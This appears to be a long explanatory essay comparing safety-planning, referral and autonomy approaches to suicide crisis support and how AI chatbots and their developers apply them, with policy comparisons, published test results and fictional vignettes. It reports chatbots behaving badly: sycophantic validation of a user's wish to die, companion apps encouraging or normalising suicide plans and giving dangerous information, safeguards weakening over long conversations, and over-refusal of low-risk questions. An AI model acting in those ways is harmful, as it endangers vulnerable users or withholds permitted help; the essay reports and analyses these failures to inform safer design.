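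The trial didn't test non-coercion either. Peers asked about suicidal thoughts at every meeting and followed a script for deciding when to involve a clinician, and the researchers suggest that such protocols may have affected peers' relationships with participants. The results do show why testimonials aren't enough. In interviews afterwards, nearly half of the participants said their peer had reduced their suicidal thoughts or their risk of an attempt. Yet average scores for suicidal thoughts fell from about 22 out of 38 to below 5 whether or not people had a peer.

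Peer respites are houses where people in crisis can stay for a short time with staff who have been through crises themselves. Only 36 were known in the United States as of 2024, according to *Financing peer crisis respites in the US*. In the best trial of a similar house, from 2008, Thomas Greenfield and colleagues randomly assigned 393 adults facing involuntary hospital care in California to a locked psychiatric unit or an unlocked house run by people who had used mental health services. Those in the house improved more and were much more satisfied. This is good evidence that some people who would normally be locked up can do well in an unlocked house. But the trial couldn't show whether the house prevented suicides, and some respites turn away people in the most extreme states.

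Studies of whether Samaritans reduces suicide rates have reached different results. In 1968 Christopher Bagley reported that suicides had fallen in English towns with a Samaritans branch, compared with similar towns without one. Jennings, Barraclough and Moss repeated the comparison in 1978 with different ways of matching the towns and found no significant difference. The charity's long history therefore shows that a large helpline can operate with very little force, but not that its approach saves more lives than 988's.

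### Respecting a choice without agreeing with despair

A helper can leave Daniel's decisions to him without agreeing with his opinion of himself. When he says his family would manage fine without him, the helper can accept that he feels this and still doubt that it is true. Alternatives facilitators often do this by asking questions. If someone feels worthless, Cutler and Mazel-Carlton suggest asking whether a person or an experience gave them that message, or what they think makes a person worthy. Clinicians are often more direct. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a skilled therapist who acknowledges the pain and then gently questions the belief, perhaps by offering to look at the evidence together.

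This distinction may be harder to maintain in a chatbot. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This can make a chatbot sycophantic, going along with what the user believes. The autonomy school's language could make the problem worse if a developer used it carelessly. Western Mass RLC's charter calls suicidal thoughts "valid responses to painful experiences". A facilitator who has been suicidal will understand this to mean that the thoughts make sense given what has happened. A chatbot instructed to validate users and never judge them may also validate a user's conclusion that they should die.

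The social worker Stacey Freedenthal, who runs Speaking of Suicide, asked ChatGPT how it might reply to someone who felt worthless, unlovable and a burden. The sample reply was sympathetic but repeated the idea of being a burden without questioning it. This was one hypothetical example from a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how often chatbots do this. The psychiatrist Allen Frances thinks the danger is serious enough that suicidal people shouldn't discuss their thoughts with chatbots at all. Freedenthal would rather they talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided developers can train it not to encourage suicide.

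Chatbots can also disagree with a user without threatening force. Freedenthal describes an anonymous software engineer who showed ChatGPT a goodbye note. Without calling anyone, ChatGPT disputed each of her reasons for dying, drawing on what she had told it in earlier conversations, and she says this saved her life. This is a single anecdote, and an Alternatives facilitator would probably have asked more questions and argued less.

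A support group also has protections that a chatbot lacks. If Daniel told a group that his family would be fine without him, another member might say that they had once been just as sure about their own family and had been wrong. A chatbot is usually the only other participant in the conversation, and its safeguards can weaken as the conversation goes on. It can offer validation and curiosity, but it has no suicidal past to be vulnerable about, and inventing one would be a lie. It also can't offer a group to return to each week, though it could help Daniel find one.

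A good reply to Daniel might be, "I won't contact anyone unless you ask me to. I doubt your family would be fine without you, though. What happened tonight?" This reply lets him decide whether anyone is contacted, while disagreeing with him about his family. But a chatbot can honestly promise not to contact anyone unasked only if its developer has no system that might alert someone without the user's request.

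## What today's assistants do

A promise not to contact anyone would be more honest from Claude than from ChatGPT. Anthropic's published protocol for users at risk of suicide covers detection, helpline numbers and continued support from Claude, but doesn't include alerting relatives or emergency services. OpenAI may alert a contact the user has chosen, or a teenager's parents. Claude's promise would still need a caveat, because Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from a third party, and the protocol doesn't cover what staff may do in those cases.

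### Company policies

In its post on user wellbeing, Anthropic says that Claude should respond to suicidal thoughts with compassion and point the user towards human support, such as a helpline, a mental health professional or a trusted friend. Anthropic teaches this partly by rewarding suitable replies in training and partly through the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic also uses a detector to show a helpline banner to users who may be having suicidal thoughts. The detector also reacts to fiction about suicide and to people who are worried about someone else, so a novelist will sometimes see the banner, but this does little harm.

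This policy draws on all three schools. Claude tries to get the user to a human helper, as the referral school recommends. But Claude is also meant to stay supportive, because people in crisis need to feel heard and less alone. It also leaves the user to decide whether to contact anyone. Samaritans could accept both points. Safety planning has a smaller role, through the link to Koko's tool.

The policy is harsher on teenagers. Claude is only for adults, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, including when users mention their age in a conversation. A 15-year-old who gives their age while describing suicidal thoughts could therefore lose access to Claude. The post describes no exception for a crisis.

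OpenAI does let teenagers use ChatGPT, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains how ChatGPT should treat those aged 13 to 17. The Model Spec is OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. For teenagers, safety comes first even when it conflicts with other goals. ChatGPT should encourage them to seek support offline and, if the risk is imminent, urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. It should also take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret, which is close to the opposite of Trans Lifeline's policy. Some adults will be treated the same way, because OpenAI applies the rules for teenagers when it can't be confident of a user's age.

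OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May, the biggest change since Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' practices in February 2026. For adults who sign up, it moved ChatGPT towards the referral school. The table compares the two companies' policies with what researchers observed in other products. The ChatGPT column draws on OpenAI's announcements about teenagers and Trusted Contact. The last two columns come from a test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

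| | ChatGPT (policy) | Claude (policy) | Gemini (test) | Character.AI and Replika (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | Yes, with stricter limits for teenagers | Yes | Yes, for 20 turns | Yes, for 20 turns |
| Coping steps | "Safer alternatives" for teenagers | Avoids any that cause physical discomfort | Some, such as distractions | About one grounding step per conversation |
| Safety plan | Not mentioned | Link to Koko's tool | Not scored | Not scored |
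| Helpline or other crisis referral | Yes | Yes, in the banner and from Claude | In at least 87% of conversations about a suicide plan | In 18% of conversations about a suicide plan |
| Alert to others | A chosen contact or a linked parent | None in the protocol | Not tested | Not tested |

Liao and colleagues report only a combined referral figure for Gemini and three other assistants, so the 87% is the lowest that Gemini's own figure could be.

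### Companion apps compared with general assistants

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, compared four general assistants with Character.AI and Replika, companion apps whose characters act as friends, partners or confidants. On Character.AI, they tested a best friend, a bully and a therapist. The team invented six people aged 13 to 68 and had a language model play each one in 20-turn conversations. The person had suicidal thoughts in every conversation and a plan in half of them. The team ran every combination ten times, which produced 960 conversations.

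Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, or red flags, and seven kinds of protective behaviour. One reply could receive several flags. The last column of the table adds up the three most serious kinds of red flag: making suicide seem attractive or normal, encouraging a step towards it, and giving dangerous information.

| | Conversations in which it fully recognised the danger | Conversations with five or more red flags | Gravest flags per conversation about a plan |
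|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3% | 10.0% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 35.8% | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 1.3 |
| Character.AI and Replika | 44.2–58.3% | 76.7–92.5% | 3.7–6.2 |

The companion apps did badly on every measure. In 170 of their 240 conversations about a suicide plan, they committed at least one of the three most serious failures. The character labelled a therapist had the highest share of conversations with five or more red flags. In one published example, Character.AI's content filter did not interrupt until turn 18, long after the simulated user had begun describing a plan. The character carried on as before in the next turn and never mentioned a crisis service.

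An app that keeps a suicidal person company and never mentions a helpline resembles the autonomy school only superficially. Samaritans volunteers ask about suicide and hope the caller will live, whereas these apps' characters often went along with a user's plan to die.

Liao and colleagues put Grok in the same high-harm group as the companion apps because it collected about as many red flags as Replika. But two-thirds of Grok's flags in conversations about a plan were for acting as a substitute for professional care or human contact. Those are real risks for a lonely user but less serious than encouraging a suicide attempt, and the total counts every flag equally. Counting only the most serious flags, Grok is much closer to Gemini than to the companion apps, and GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude.

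The schools would also disagree about some of the flags. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's flags were for displacing human contact. In a published example from Grok, the judge flagged an offer to be there at any hour of the night. Someone in the referral school would worry that such an offer keeps the user from calling anyone, while someone in the autonomy school might see it as good company through the night. Only four of the six outside experts who reviewed the definitions accepted the one for substituting professional care, which was the most frequent flag for companion apps once the user had a plan. The researchers revised the definitions afterwards.

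The differences between products are too large for disputes of this kind to explain, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The simulated users lived in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, and one OpenAI model judged another. The results also describe products as they were between May and July 2026, and companion apps often change without notice.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

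Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes two kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. In the first, Claude answers a single message. Recent models gave a harmless reply to at least 98.8% of the risky messages and refused less than 0.5% of the harmless ones, so these tests no longer distinguish much between models.

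Tests that use longer conversations are more revealing. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's situation and tactics, an older Claude model plays the user, and the new model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. According to Anthropic's earlier account of these tests, appropriate behaviour includes asking clarifying questions, offering resources without being overbearing, and neither refusing nor revealing too much. The July results are below, with margins of error in brackets.

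| | Through the API, without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | Not available there |

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported "some regressions" in how they responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. The table is consistent with that account but can't confirm it, because the margins of error for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 overlap. It does show that Fable 5 went wrong far less often with the system prompt, in about one conversation in 25, than without it, in about four in ten. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to add similar safeguards.

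These scores can't safely be compared with older ones. Anthropic earlier reported 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, also without a system prompt, which is higher than any score in the table. But Anthropic updates its tests regularly, and the July card gives no score for Opus 4.5 on the current version, so the later models may be worse or the test conversations may be harder.

The written findings are more informative than the percentages. Anthropic found that Opus 5 less often told users it would always be there for them, which Anthropic counts as progress, and that it made fewer assumptions about why people harm themselves. But its replies were often too long for someone in distress, and it speculated about diagnoses. It also sometimes suggested substitutes for self-injury, which Anthropic calls clinically contested. These problems appeared mainly without the system prompt.

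Anthropic also criticises Opus 5 for "unhelpful validation" of users' fears about seeking help. This criticism is reasonable if the chatbot talks someone out of calling a helpline. But some helpline callers get a visit they did not agree to, so a chatbot that has learned never to validate this fear may give false reassurance.

### Real conversations with a mental health chatbot

Simulated users tend to be more explicit than real ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours, which a test writer would be unlikely to think of, for self-harm and for how close they felt to acting. Ash's automatic detector missed the later messages in this code, but the chatbot itself interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

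Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. They ran each conversation through a language model four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's detector, which shows a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the rest and confirmed 80 as cases the detector had missed. In 77 of the 80, Ash had given crisis resources in its own replies. The other three concerned self-injury, and the researchers counted them as failures.

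Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, but the 800 include many conversations in which nobody was at risk. When the detector misses a real case, the chatbot fails to step in 3 times in 80, or nearly 4% of the time, which is still a good result for a second safeguard.

Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations to check for cases that the flagging had missed. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. But six cases are too few to show how often Ash fails users at risk. Even if it failed more than a third of them, the chance of six successes in a row would be about 5%.

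In one of the three failures, a user who wanted to hurt themselves talked to Ash until the urge passed, then left feedback saying how much it had helped. Ash gave no helpline number in that conversation, though it had given one a week earlier and gave one again three days later. The autonomy school would call this a success, and so might a safety planner, since the user got through the urge. The researchers warn that judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline can be misleading, yet their main measure depends on whether users got crisis resources.

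Ash's caution can also keep low-risk information from users. Stamatis and colleagues put McBain's 30 questions about suicide to the model behind Ash and to six general-purpose models. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, such as requests for national statistics, while the three OpenAI models always answered them. Stamatis and colleagues accept that Ash's low rate could reflect indiscriminate avoidance rather than good judgement.

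### Telling a model that someone is suicidal

A chatbot can respond badly because it fails to detect a crisis, or because it detects one but handles it poorly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) found both problems. The study had five models answer 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, three times each. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm and four other kinds of crisis. A language model then rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written with psychologists and people with lived experience.

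The models were generally reliable when the user was explicit. They did worse with indirect signs, relied on stock phrases and often ignored the user's circumstances. OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini gave harmful replies much more often than its gpt-5-nano, which rarely did. Since gpt-5-nano is a very small model, Arnaiz-Rodriguez reasonably concludes that safety training matters more than size.

*Risk and Refusal*, the October 2026 study whose reply instructions appeared earlier, more directly separates recognizing risk from responding to it. The researchers gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. The models saw a post either alone or with labels describing the signs of risk, a response protocol written with clinicians, or both. A language model judged whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking distress,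 giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

Labels alone made models more willing to engage, but not reliably safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the labels significantly increased the share of faulty replies for four of the eight models and significantly reduced it for none. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that refused most often, is an example of this pattern.

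| What Llama received with the Reddit post | Replies that refused to engage | Replies with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 12.9% | 55.5% |
| Risk labels | 1.2% | 71.8% |
| Clinicians' protocol | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Both | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The protocol alone significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the protocol with labels did so in all 24. The protocol also reduced refusals among the models that refused most. With the label alone, some models became more attentive but invented support services or recommended needless escalation. A developer who has built a good detector therefore still needs to tell the model what to do when the detector goes off.

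The protocol that did so well belongs firmly to the referral school. *Risk and Refusal* prescribes the same kind of reply to any post that expresses a thought of suicide or of wanting to die, whether the person has a passive wish to be dead or a plan. The reply is a "brief safety bridge" to human help, in under about 150 words. The model expresses concern, acknowledges the person's distress in a sentence or two, gives the emergency and crisis numbers, urges the person to contact someone they trust, and asks whether they are safe. It must not offer coping exercises, solve problems or try to talk the person out of their feelings.

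A short script also leaves little room for mistakes. A model that isn't allowed to discuss treatment is unlikely to give wrong information about it, and one of the 29 possible faults is failing to defer to professionals. The study is good evidence that clear instructions reduce bad replies. It can't show that this protocol would help people more than one that began a safety plan, because the researchers didn't test a protocol of that kind and ended each exchange after one reply.

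### The school behind the score

Suppose one chatbot answers Daniel with a kind sentence and a helpline number, then says nothing more. Another talks with him supportively for an hour and never mentions outside help. The table shows how each would probably score under the rules used in these studies and in Judd's test with therapists.

| Scoring rules | Kind sentence and helpline number | Supportive hour without a referral |
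|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | Success | Failure |
| Liao and colleagues | Passes | Passes, unless the chatbot seems to replace people or professionals |
| *Risk and Refusal* | Counts as a refusal | Counts as engaged, but may lose marks for not deferring to professionals |
| Judd and colleagues | Credit for empathy and the resource | Credit for empathy and for inviting him to say more |
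| Anthropic's long conversations | Marked down for asking nothing | Marked down for offering no resources |

Anyone who gives a response credit for including a helpline number accepts part of the referral school's argument. That may be right, but the score can't then be used as evidence that referral works better. If a developer trains a model to do well under rules that give this credit, the model will mention a helpline every time, including to Daniel on the evening he asks it to stop.

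Evaluations disagree about whether a chatbot should invite the user to continue the conversation. Judd's team treated such invitations as good practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose test Stamatis and colleagues repeated, counted suggestions for follow-up as a fault because they keep people using the product. These judgments can both be right, since Judd's clients were describing their distress, while many of the campaign group's prompts sought harmful material and a follow-up might offer more of it. If a developer combined the two scores without looking at the conversations, the same sentence would count both for and against the chatbot.

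A chatbot gets no credit under any of the published criteria for helping Daniel finish a written plan or for asking his permission before involving his brother.

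## Four conversations under each school

The schools are easier to compare through specific conversations than through scores. The four people below are fictional, and each writes to a general-purpose chatbot that strictly follows one school. In each example, the developer has built whatever that school needs. For the referral school, this includes trained reviewers who can call the emergency services, although no AI company appears to have this for suicidal adults.

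### An adult who doesn't want a helpline

Helen, 52, has wished on and off for twenty years that she wouldn't wake up, but she has never made a plan. One evening she tells the chatbot that the feeling is back and adds, "Please don't give me a helpline. I know the number by heart."

| School | What the assistant says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | "No helpline, then. Is tonight like the other times, or is something different? What usually gets you through?" | Helps her write down what works, and asks which professional, if any, she wants in the plan |
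| Referral and escalation | "I'm sorry it's back. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight? Does your doctor know about this?" | Shows the number anyway, and helps her prepare for an appointment |
| Autonomy and non-coercion | "I'll leave the helpline out. What has this week been like?" | Listens for as long as she likes, and offers outside help if she seems open to it |

These replies differ mainly in order and tone. They disagree most over the helpline number, and helplines' own guidance gives the referral school little reason to insist on it. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide for crisis lines, recommends training workers to explore why a caller is reluctant to use other services, "to avoid simply offering referrals". *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* (2020), which covers repeat callers to 988, suggests that the counsellor and caller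 phone a provider together, because the caller may have struggled with a list of referrals before. Similarly, a chatbot could help Helen write to her doctor.

The same guidance warns against assuming that Helen is safe because she has felt this way before. According to LifeLine International, people who contact crisis lines frequently are more likely to be suicidal than other callers. 988's rule of asking everyone about suicide applies to repeat callers too.

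The assistant most needs to know whether tonight is different for Helen. If she has begun to think about how she would do it, or has lost something that kept her going, even a helper in the autonomy school has reason to offer more help. If this is the feeling she has lived with for years, repeating a number she knows by heart does very little. Trans Lifeline believes many of its callers can manage long-standing suicidal thoughts, particularly when they can talk about them openly.

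The schools would disagree more if Helen came back every night. Helplines have to ration their time. In an Australian study that LifeLine International cites, frequent callers accounted for 60.1% of all calls. *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers* (Cahan, 2023) reports that a 988 centre in Wisconsin limited its service to frequent callers when demand surged. 988 centres may restrict the length or frequency of contacts, preferably by agreement with the caller, but may not block anyone. LifeLine International says that refusing calls as a punishment may be harmful, and describes an Australian proposal to give frequent callers a specially trained worker and set calling times.

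A chatbot has no queue, so its developer can't justify limits by pointing to other callers. The only good reason to limit Helen's nightly conversations would be her own interests, for instance if the conversations were replacing the people in her life. A helper in the referral school would steer her towards regular care. One in the autonomy school would ask whether the conversations were helping, and believe her answer.

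### An adult who intends to act tonight

Owen, 41, writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. He hasn't begun an attempt. He refuses to contact anyone and doesn't want the chatbot to do so either.

| School | What the assistant says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | "I want you to be alive tomorrow. While we talk, can you move away from anything you could use?" | Skips most of the plan and works on the next hour; alerts emergency services if that fails |
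| Referral and escalation | "I'm very worried that you'll die tonight. Will you talk to a crisis counsellor while I stay here? If you can't stay safe, I'll have to ask for someone to come." | Brings in a reviewer at once, who calls emergency services if Owen still refuses |
| Autonomy and non-coercion | "I don't want you to die. I won't send anyone unless you ask me to. Does any part of you want to be here tomorrow?" | Keeps talking and keeps offering to get help, but never does so without his agreement |

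For the first half hour, the three conversations might look much alike. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who would have a chatbot begin with "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes" and offer a connection to 988. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) want the chatbot to stay supportive before and during a referral, and to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects. Owen would still make the decision if the chatbot recommended an ambulance rather than sending one.

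Owen may also change his mind. *Suicide Calls Guidance* (Momtazian and McCarthy, 2024) advises volunteers at Nightlines, which are student-run helplines, not to push a caller who refuses help, but to keep talking and offer again every 15 to 20 minutes. It cites interviews with survivors which indicate that about two-thirds of attempts followed less than an hour of consideration. To repeat the offer on this schedule, a chatbot would need its developer to supply the time that had passed between messages.

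If Owen keeps refusing, the schools conflict, because 988 Lifeline's counsellors would have to send help and Trans Lifeline's would not. Under 988 Lifeline's rules, a stated desire and intent to die, with the ability to carry it out, can be enough for imminent risk, which requires counsellors to send help.

Many British helplines fall somewhere in between, and much depends on whether the caller has said where they are. Momtazian and McCarthy offer each Nightline a choice of three rules:

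- Call for help if the caller gives a specific location, which counts as implicit consent.
- Call for help only if the caller gives a specific location and then becomes incoherent or unconscious.
- Call for help only if the caller explicitly agrees.

Under CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy*, staff act without consent when a suicide attempt is under way and they already have the details emergency services need. Self Injury Support calls an ambulance if it knows who and where the person is and believes they are at risk of significant harm or death, and it always tells them it is doing so.

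The reasoning behind implicit consent is that callers wouldn't give an exact location unless part of them wanted help. Volunteers explain the rule so that callers can decide whether to reveal their location. That compromise doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot. If Owen gave the company his address to pay for a subscription, he wasn't asking for an ambulance. To copy the Nightline rule, a developer would have to make the chatbot ignore his account details, tell him what will happen if he reveals his location, ask for it, and send nobody if he declines.

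Two facts could narrow the disagreement. If Owen agrees to move away from danger and keep talking, even 988's rules favour working with him over sending someone against his will. If he has already begun an attempt, both the planning and referral schools would send help immediately, as would many services that normally wait for consent. But if he hasn't begun, has something dangerous within reach and refuses every suggestion, learning more about him won't settle the matter, because the schools disagree about whether anyone may take the decision away from him.

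### A 15-year-old who asks for secrecy

Maya is 15. She has thought about suicide most days for a month and has some idea of how she would do it, but says she doesn't intend to. She writes, "Promise you won't tell anyone, especially not my mum."

| School | What the assistant says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | "I can't promise that nobody will find out. Is there an adult you'd find it easier to tell?" | Starts a plan with her and helps her practise telling that adult, who can also make her home safer |
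| Referral and escalation | "I'm glad you told me. I can't keep this secret if your life may be in danger. Can we work out how your mum should hear about it?" | Offers a young people's helpline, and alerts a parent if the danger looks serious |
| Autonomy and non-coercion | "I won't tell anyone unless you want me to. What are you afraid would happen if your mum knew?" | Keeps talking, and helps her tell someone if she decides to |

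The promise in the last row would be false if the company might alert a parent, as OpenAI might. OpenAI's guidance also mentions sharing information that emergency responders need to protect a teenager. A chatbot whose company might share information in these ways has to refuse Maya's request, even if she might then stop talking.

Maya has asked the chatbot not to tell anyone and, in particular, not to tell her mother. Childline, a British helpline for children, treats these two requests differently. In one *Ask Sam Letter*, a published reply to a child's question, it says it can usually keep suicidal thoughts private and passes them on only when it believes the child's life may be in danger. In another, it promises never to tell parents or carers what a child has said, though it might contact an ambulance or a social worker instead.

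Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* also states that counsellors try to talk to the child first about who would be best to tell and what might happen next. If they can't, they send a message to the child's account afterwards to explain. Counsellors can see a caller's phone number, or the internet address of someone who writes online, so they may be able to send help even if the child won't give a name.

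AI companies tend to go to the parents instead, who are often the only adults they can reach. Childline's rules show that a service can refuse a child complete secrecy without telling a parent first. A developer that wanted to follow these rules would need an arrangement with a child protection service or a helpline, which is harder to set up than an email to a linked account.

The assistant may also not know the user's age. Mental Health Innovations, which runs a British text line, tries to find this out in every conversation, partly so that it follows the right laws. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their argument for empowering users to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards for younger children.

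Maya has given her age, so the assistant should find out how much danger she is in and why she doesn't want her mother to know. If she is mainly ashamed or afraid of upsetting her mother, all three schools can help her start talking to her mother. If her mother is violent, even a helper who believes in telling parents should look for another adult. If Maya is in immediate danger and refuses to involve any adult, the schools disagree again, because Childline would act without her agreement and Trans Lifeline wouldn't.

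### An adult who fears the police

Victor, 38, has suicidal thoughts again. Three years ago, he told a friend that he was suicidal. The friend called the police, and Victor spent nine days on a locked ward. He asks the chatbot, "If I tell you how bad it is, will you send them?"

| School | What the assistant says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | "I'm not sending anyone now, and I'd do it only in an emergency. What would have helped you that night instead?" | Writes a plan with him that lists only services he would accept |
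| Referral and escalation | "I won't send anyone just because you have these thoughts. I'd do it only if I believed you were about to act and couldn't stay safe." | Looks for help that doesn't involve the police, such as a mobile crisis team |
| Autonomy and non-coercion | "No. I won't send anyone unless you ask me to. What was it like last time?" | Lets him decide how much to say and whether to involve anyone |

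As long as Victor isn't about to act, the schools hardly conflict. People who want chatbots to firmly direct users to human help don't necessarily want them to involve the police. Whiteside, who favours being more directive as distress rises, belongs to a group that has urged AI companies to avoid "carceral responses", which rely on police or confinement.

988's guidance also protects Victor more than he might expect. An emergency intervention counts as voluntary only if the caller asked for it or agreed "without coercion", so agreeing only because an ambulance was coming anyway shouldn't count. Supervisors review each dispatch using a form that prompts them to consider whether the counsellor asked about a psychiatric advance directive, which Victor could write while he is well.

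Victor needs to know what the company will do with his answer. Until the assistant tells him, he may hide how bad things are, as members of the support groups in Discharged's *Will you call the police on me?* did after forced hospital stays and similar experiences. A vague answer such as "your safety is my priority" would probably confirm his fear.

The assistant can also help Victor compare other services. 988 Lifeline doesn't require callers to give a name or location, but it distinguishes "confidential" from "anonymous" and permits sharing personal information when someone is at imminent risk. Under Trans Lifeline's *Terms of Service and Privacy Policy* (2025), operators can't see a caller's number or trace the call. If a caller asks for emergency services, the operator first explains the possible risks, then needs the caller's explicit consent and exact location. Trans Lifeline is for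 trans people and those questioning their gender, so the assistant might instead look for a peer group that he could join.

If Victor later says he is about to act, his position will be much like Owen's, except that the assistant will already have told him what it will do. A broken promise could end his trust for good, so the referral school has to state its threshold at the start, even though Victor may then say less.

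### What the schools share and where they still differ

The published guidance supports some of these four rules more clearly than others: ask directly about suicide, take the pain seriously, never encourage suicide and never supply methods. People who compare the schools often assume that they agree on all four.

| Rule | Support in the schools' own guidance |
|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | Strong in safety planning, at 988 and at Samaritans, but not in Alternatives to Suicide |
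| Take the pain seriously | Strong in all three schools |
| Never encourage suicide | Consistent with the aims of all three, though not always an explicit rule |
| Never supply methods | Consistent with all three, but guidance for human helpers seldom mentions it |

Asking directly about suicide is the least clearly shared of these practices. Wildflower Alliance's *Alternatives to Suicide* says its groups assess people only on request. But the evidence favours asking. Momtazian and McCarthy cite a helpline study in which callers were more than five times as likely to disclose current suicidal thoughts when asked as to raise them unprompted.

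The difficulty with encouragement is the wording. If a caller asks whether they should kill themselves, Momtazian and McCarthy suggest replying that Nightline wishes no caller would, but that the decision is theirs. Telling a user that the decision is theirs could sound like permission when it comes from a chatbot. "No, I don't want you to die" is safer, and it doesn't force anything on the user.

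Guidance for volunteers rarely needs to mention giving out information about suicide methods, because callers don't usually ask a listener for it. A chatbot needs an explicit rule against it, because people also use chatbots to look things up. Helpers in the planning and referral schools may still ask what method the person has in mind, so that someone can put the means out of reach.

The schools also have different reasons for ending a conversation. A 988 counsellor may end a repeat caller's contact once they have gone through the options, if the caller doesn't need emergency help. Nightline's template encourages volunteers to start winding down after two hours if the caller is no longer at imminent risk. Those limits partly reflect the needs of tired volunteers and other callers, so the table gives the reasons that would still apply to a chatbot.

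| | Safety planning | Referral and escalation | Autonomy and non-coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The person gets through this crisis and is ready for the next | The person reaches qualified help alive | The person can speak freely and stays in control |
| Who decides | The person, except in an emergency | The helper, once the risk is high enough | The person; some services make exceptions for children and people unable to decide |
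| Confidentiality | The person chooses whom to tell, except in an emergency | Gives way when life is in danger | Gives way with consent or under a few stated exceptions, such as danger to others |
| Threshold for outside help | The plan can't keep the person safe | The helper judges the risk to be imminent, or an attempt has begun | The person asks for help or agrees to it |
| When the conversation may end | The person can stay safe for now and has a plan they expect to use | Someone qualified has taken over, or the danger has eased | The person has had enough |

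## How developers should choose

Clinicians can't settle these differences, because they disagree too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

How much the clinicians' disagreement matters depends on its cause. Suppose every reply has a correct rating, and clinicians sometimes miss it by chance. Each clinician would then be right about 82 to 87% of the time, and a panel of five voting by majority would be right in more than 95% of cases. But if some clinicians want a quick referral and others want the conversation to continue, the vote only reflects which school has more members on the panel. OpenAI doesn't report why the clinicians disagreed. Samaritans volunteers, or people who had survived a suicide attempt, might have voted differently. The clinicians also judged the wording of replies, not their effect on anyone.

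### Grounds for choosing

The evidence supports some parts of a policy, but no policy as a whole. Safety planning with a human helper has the best results, and helpline callers tend to feel better by the end of the call. These findings justify including both safety planning and helpline-style conversation in a chatbot's policy, but they don't show which should come first or whether either works as well when a chatbot provides it.

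A chatbot is well suited to listening patiently to someone describe a crisis at 3 a.m. and using what they say to help them make a plan. Like clinicians, it can't reliably judge who is about to attempt suicide, so developers should prefer responses that still help when the chatbot has misjudged the risk.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone can put them right.

| Mistake | Likely harm | Can it be put right? |
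|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it | Irritation | Yes, in the next message |
| Ending a conversation that was helping | The person is alone again, and may not raise the subject a second time | Only if they come back |
| Alerting a chosen contact needlessly | Embarrassment, a strained relationship | Often, if the two people talk |
| Sending police needlessly | Fear, cost, perhaps injury or detention | Partly at best |
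| Sending nobody when someone is about to act | Possible death | No |

The last row is the best argument for the referral school. Taken alone, though, it would justify sending police to everyone who mentions suicide, so a developer also has to consider how often each mistake would happen. The mistake in the second row may also cause some deaths, and the company would probably never hear of them.

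According to Kaveladze and colleagues, most people in Ajmani's survey wanted as much help as possible from the chatbot, including referrals, and worried less about possible harm. In Varadarajan's survey, people with more severe conditions were less in favor of escalation. These findings are compatible, because someone can want a list of services without wanting the chatbot's owner to call one. A developer has good reason to follow users' wishes about tone, pace and how often to repeat helpline numbers, but not to grant requests for dangerous information.

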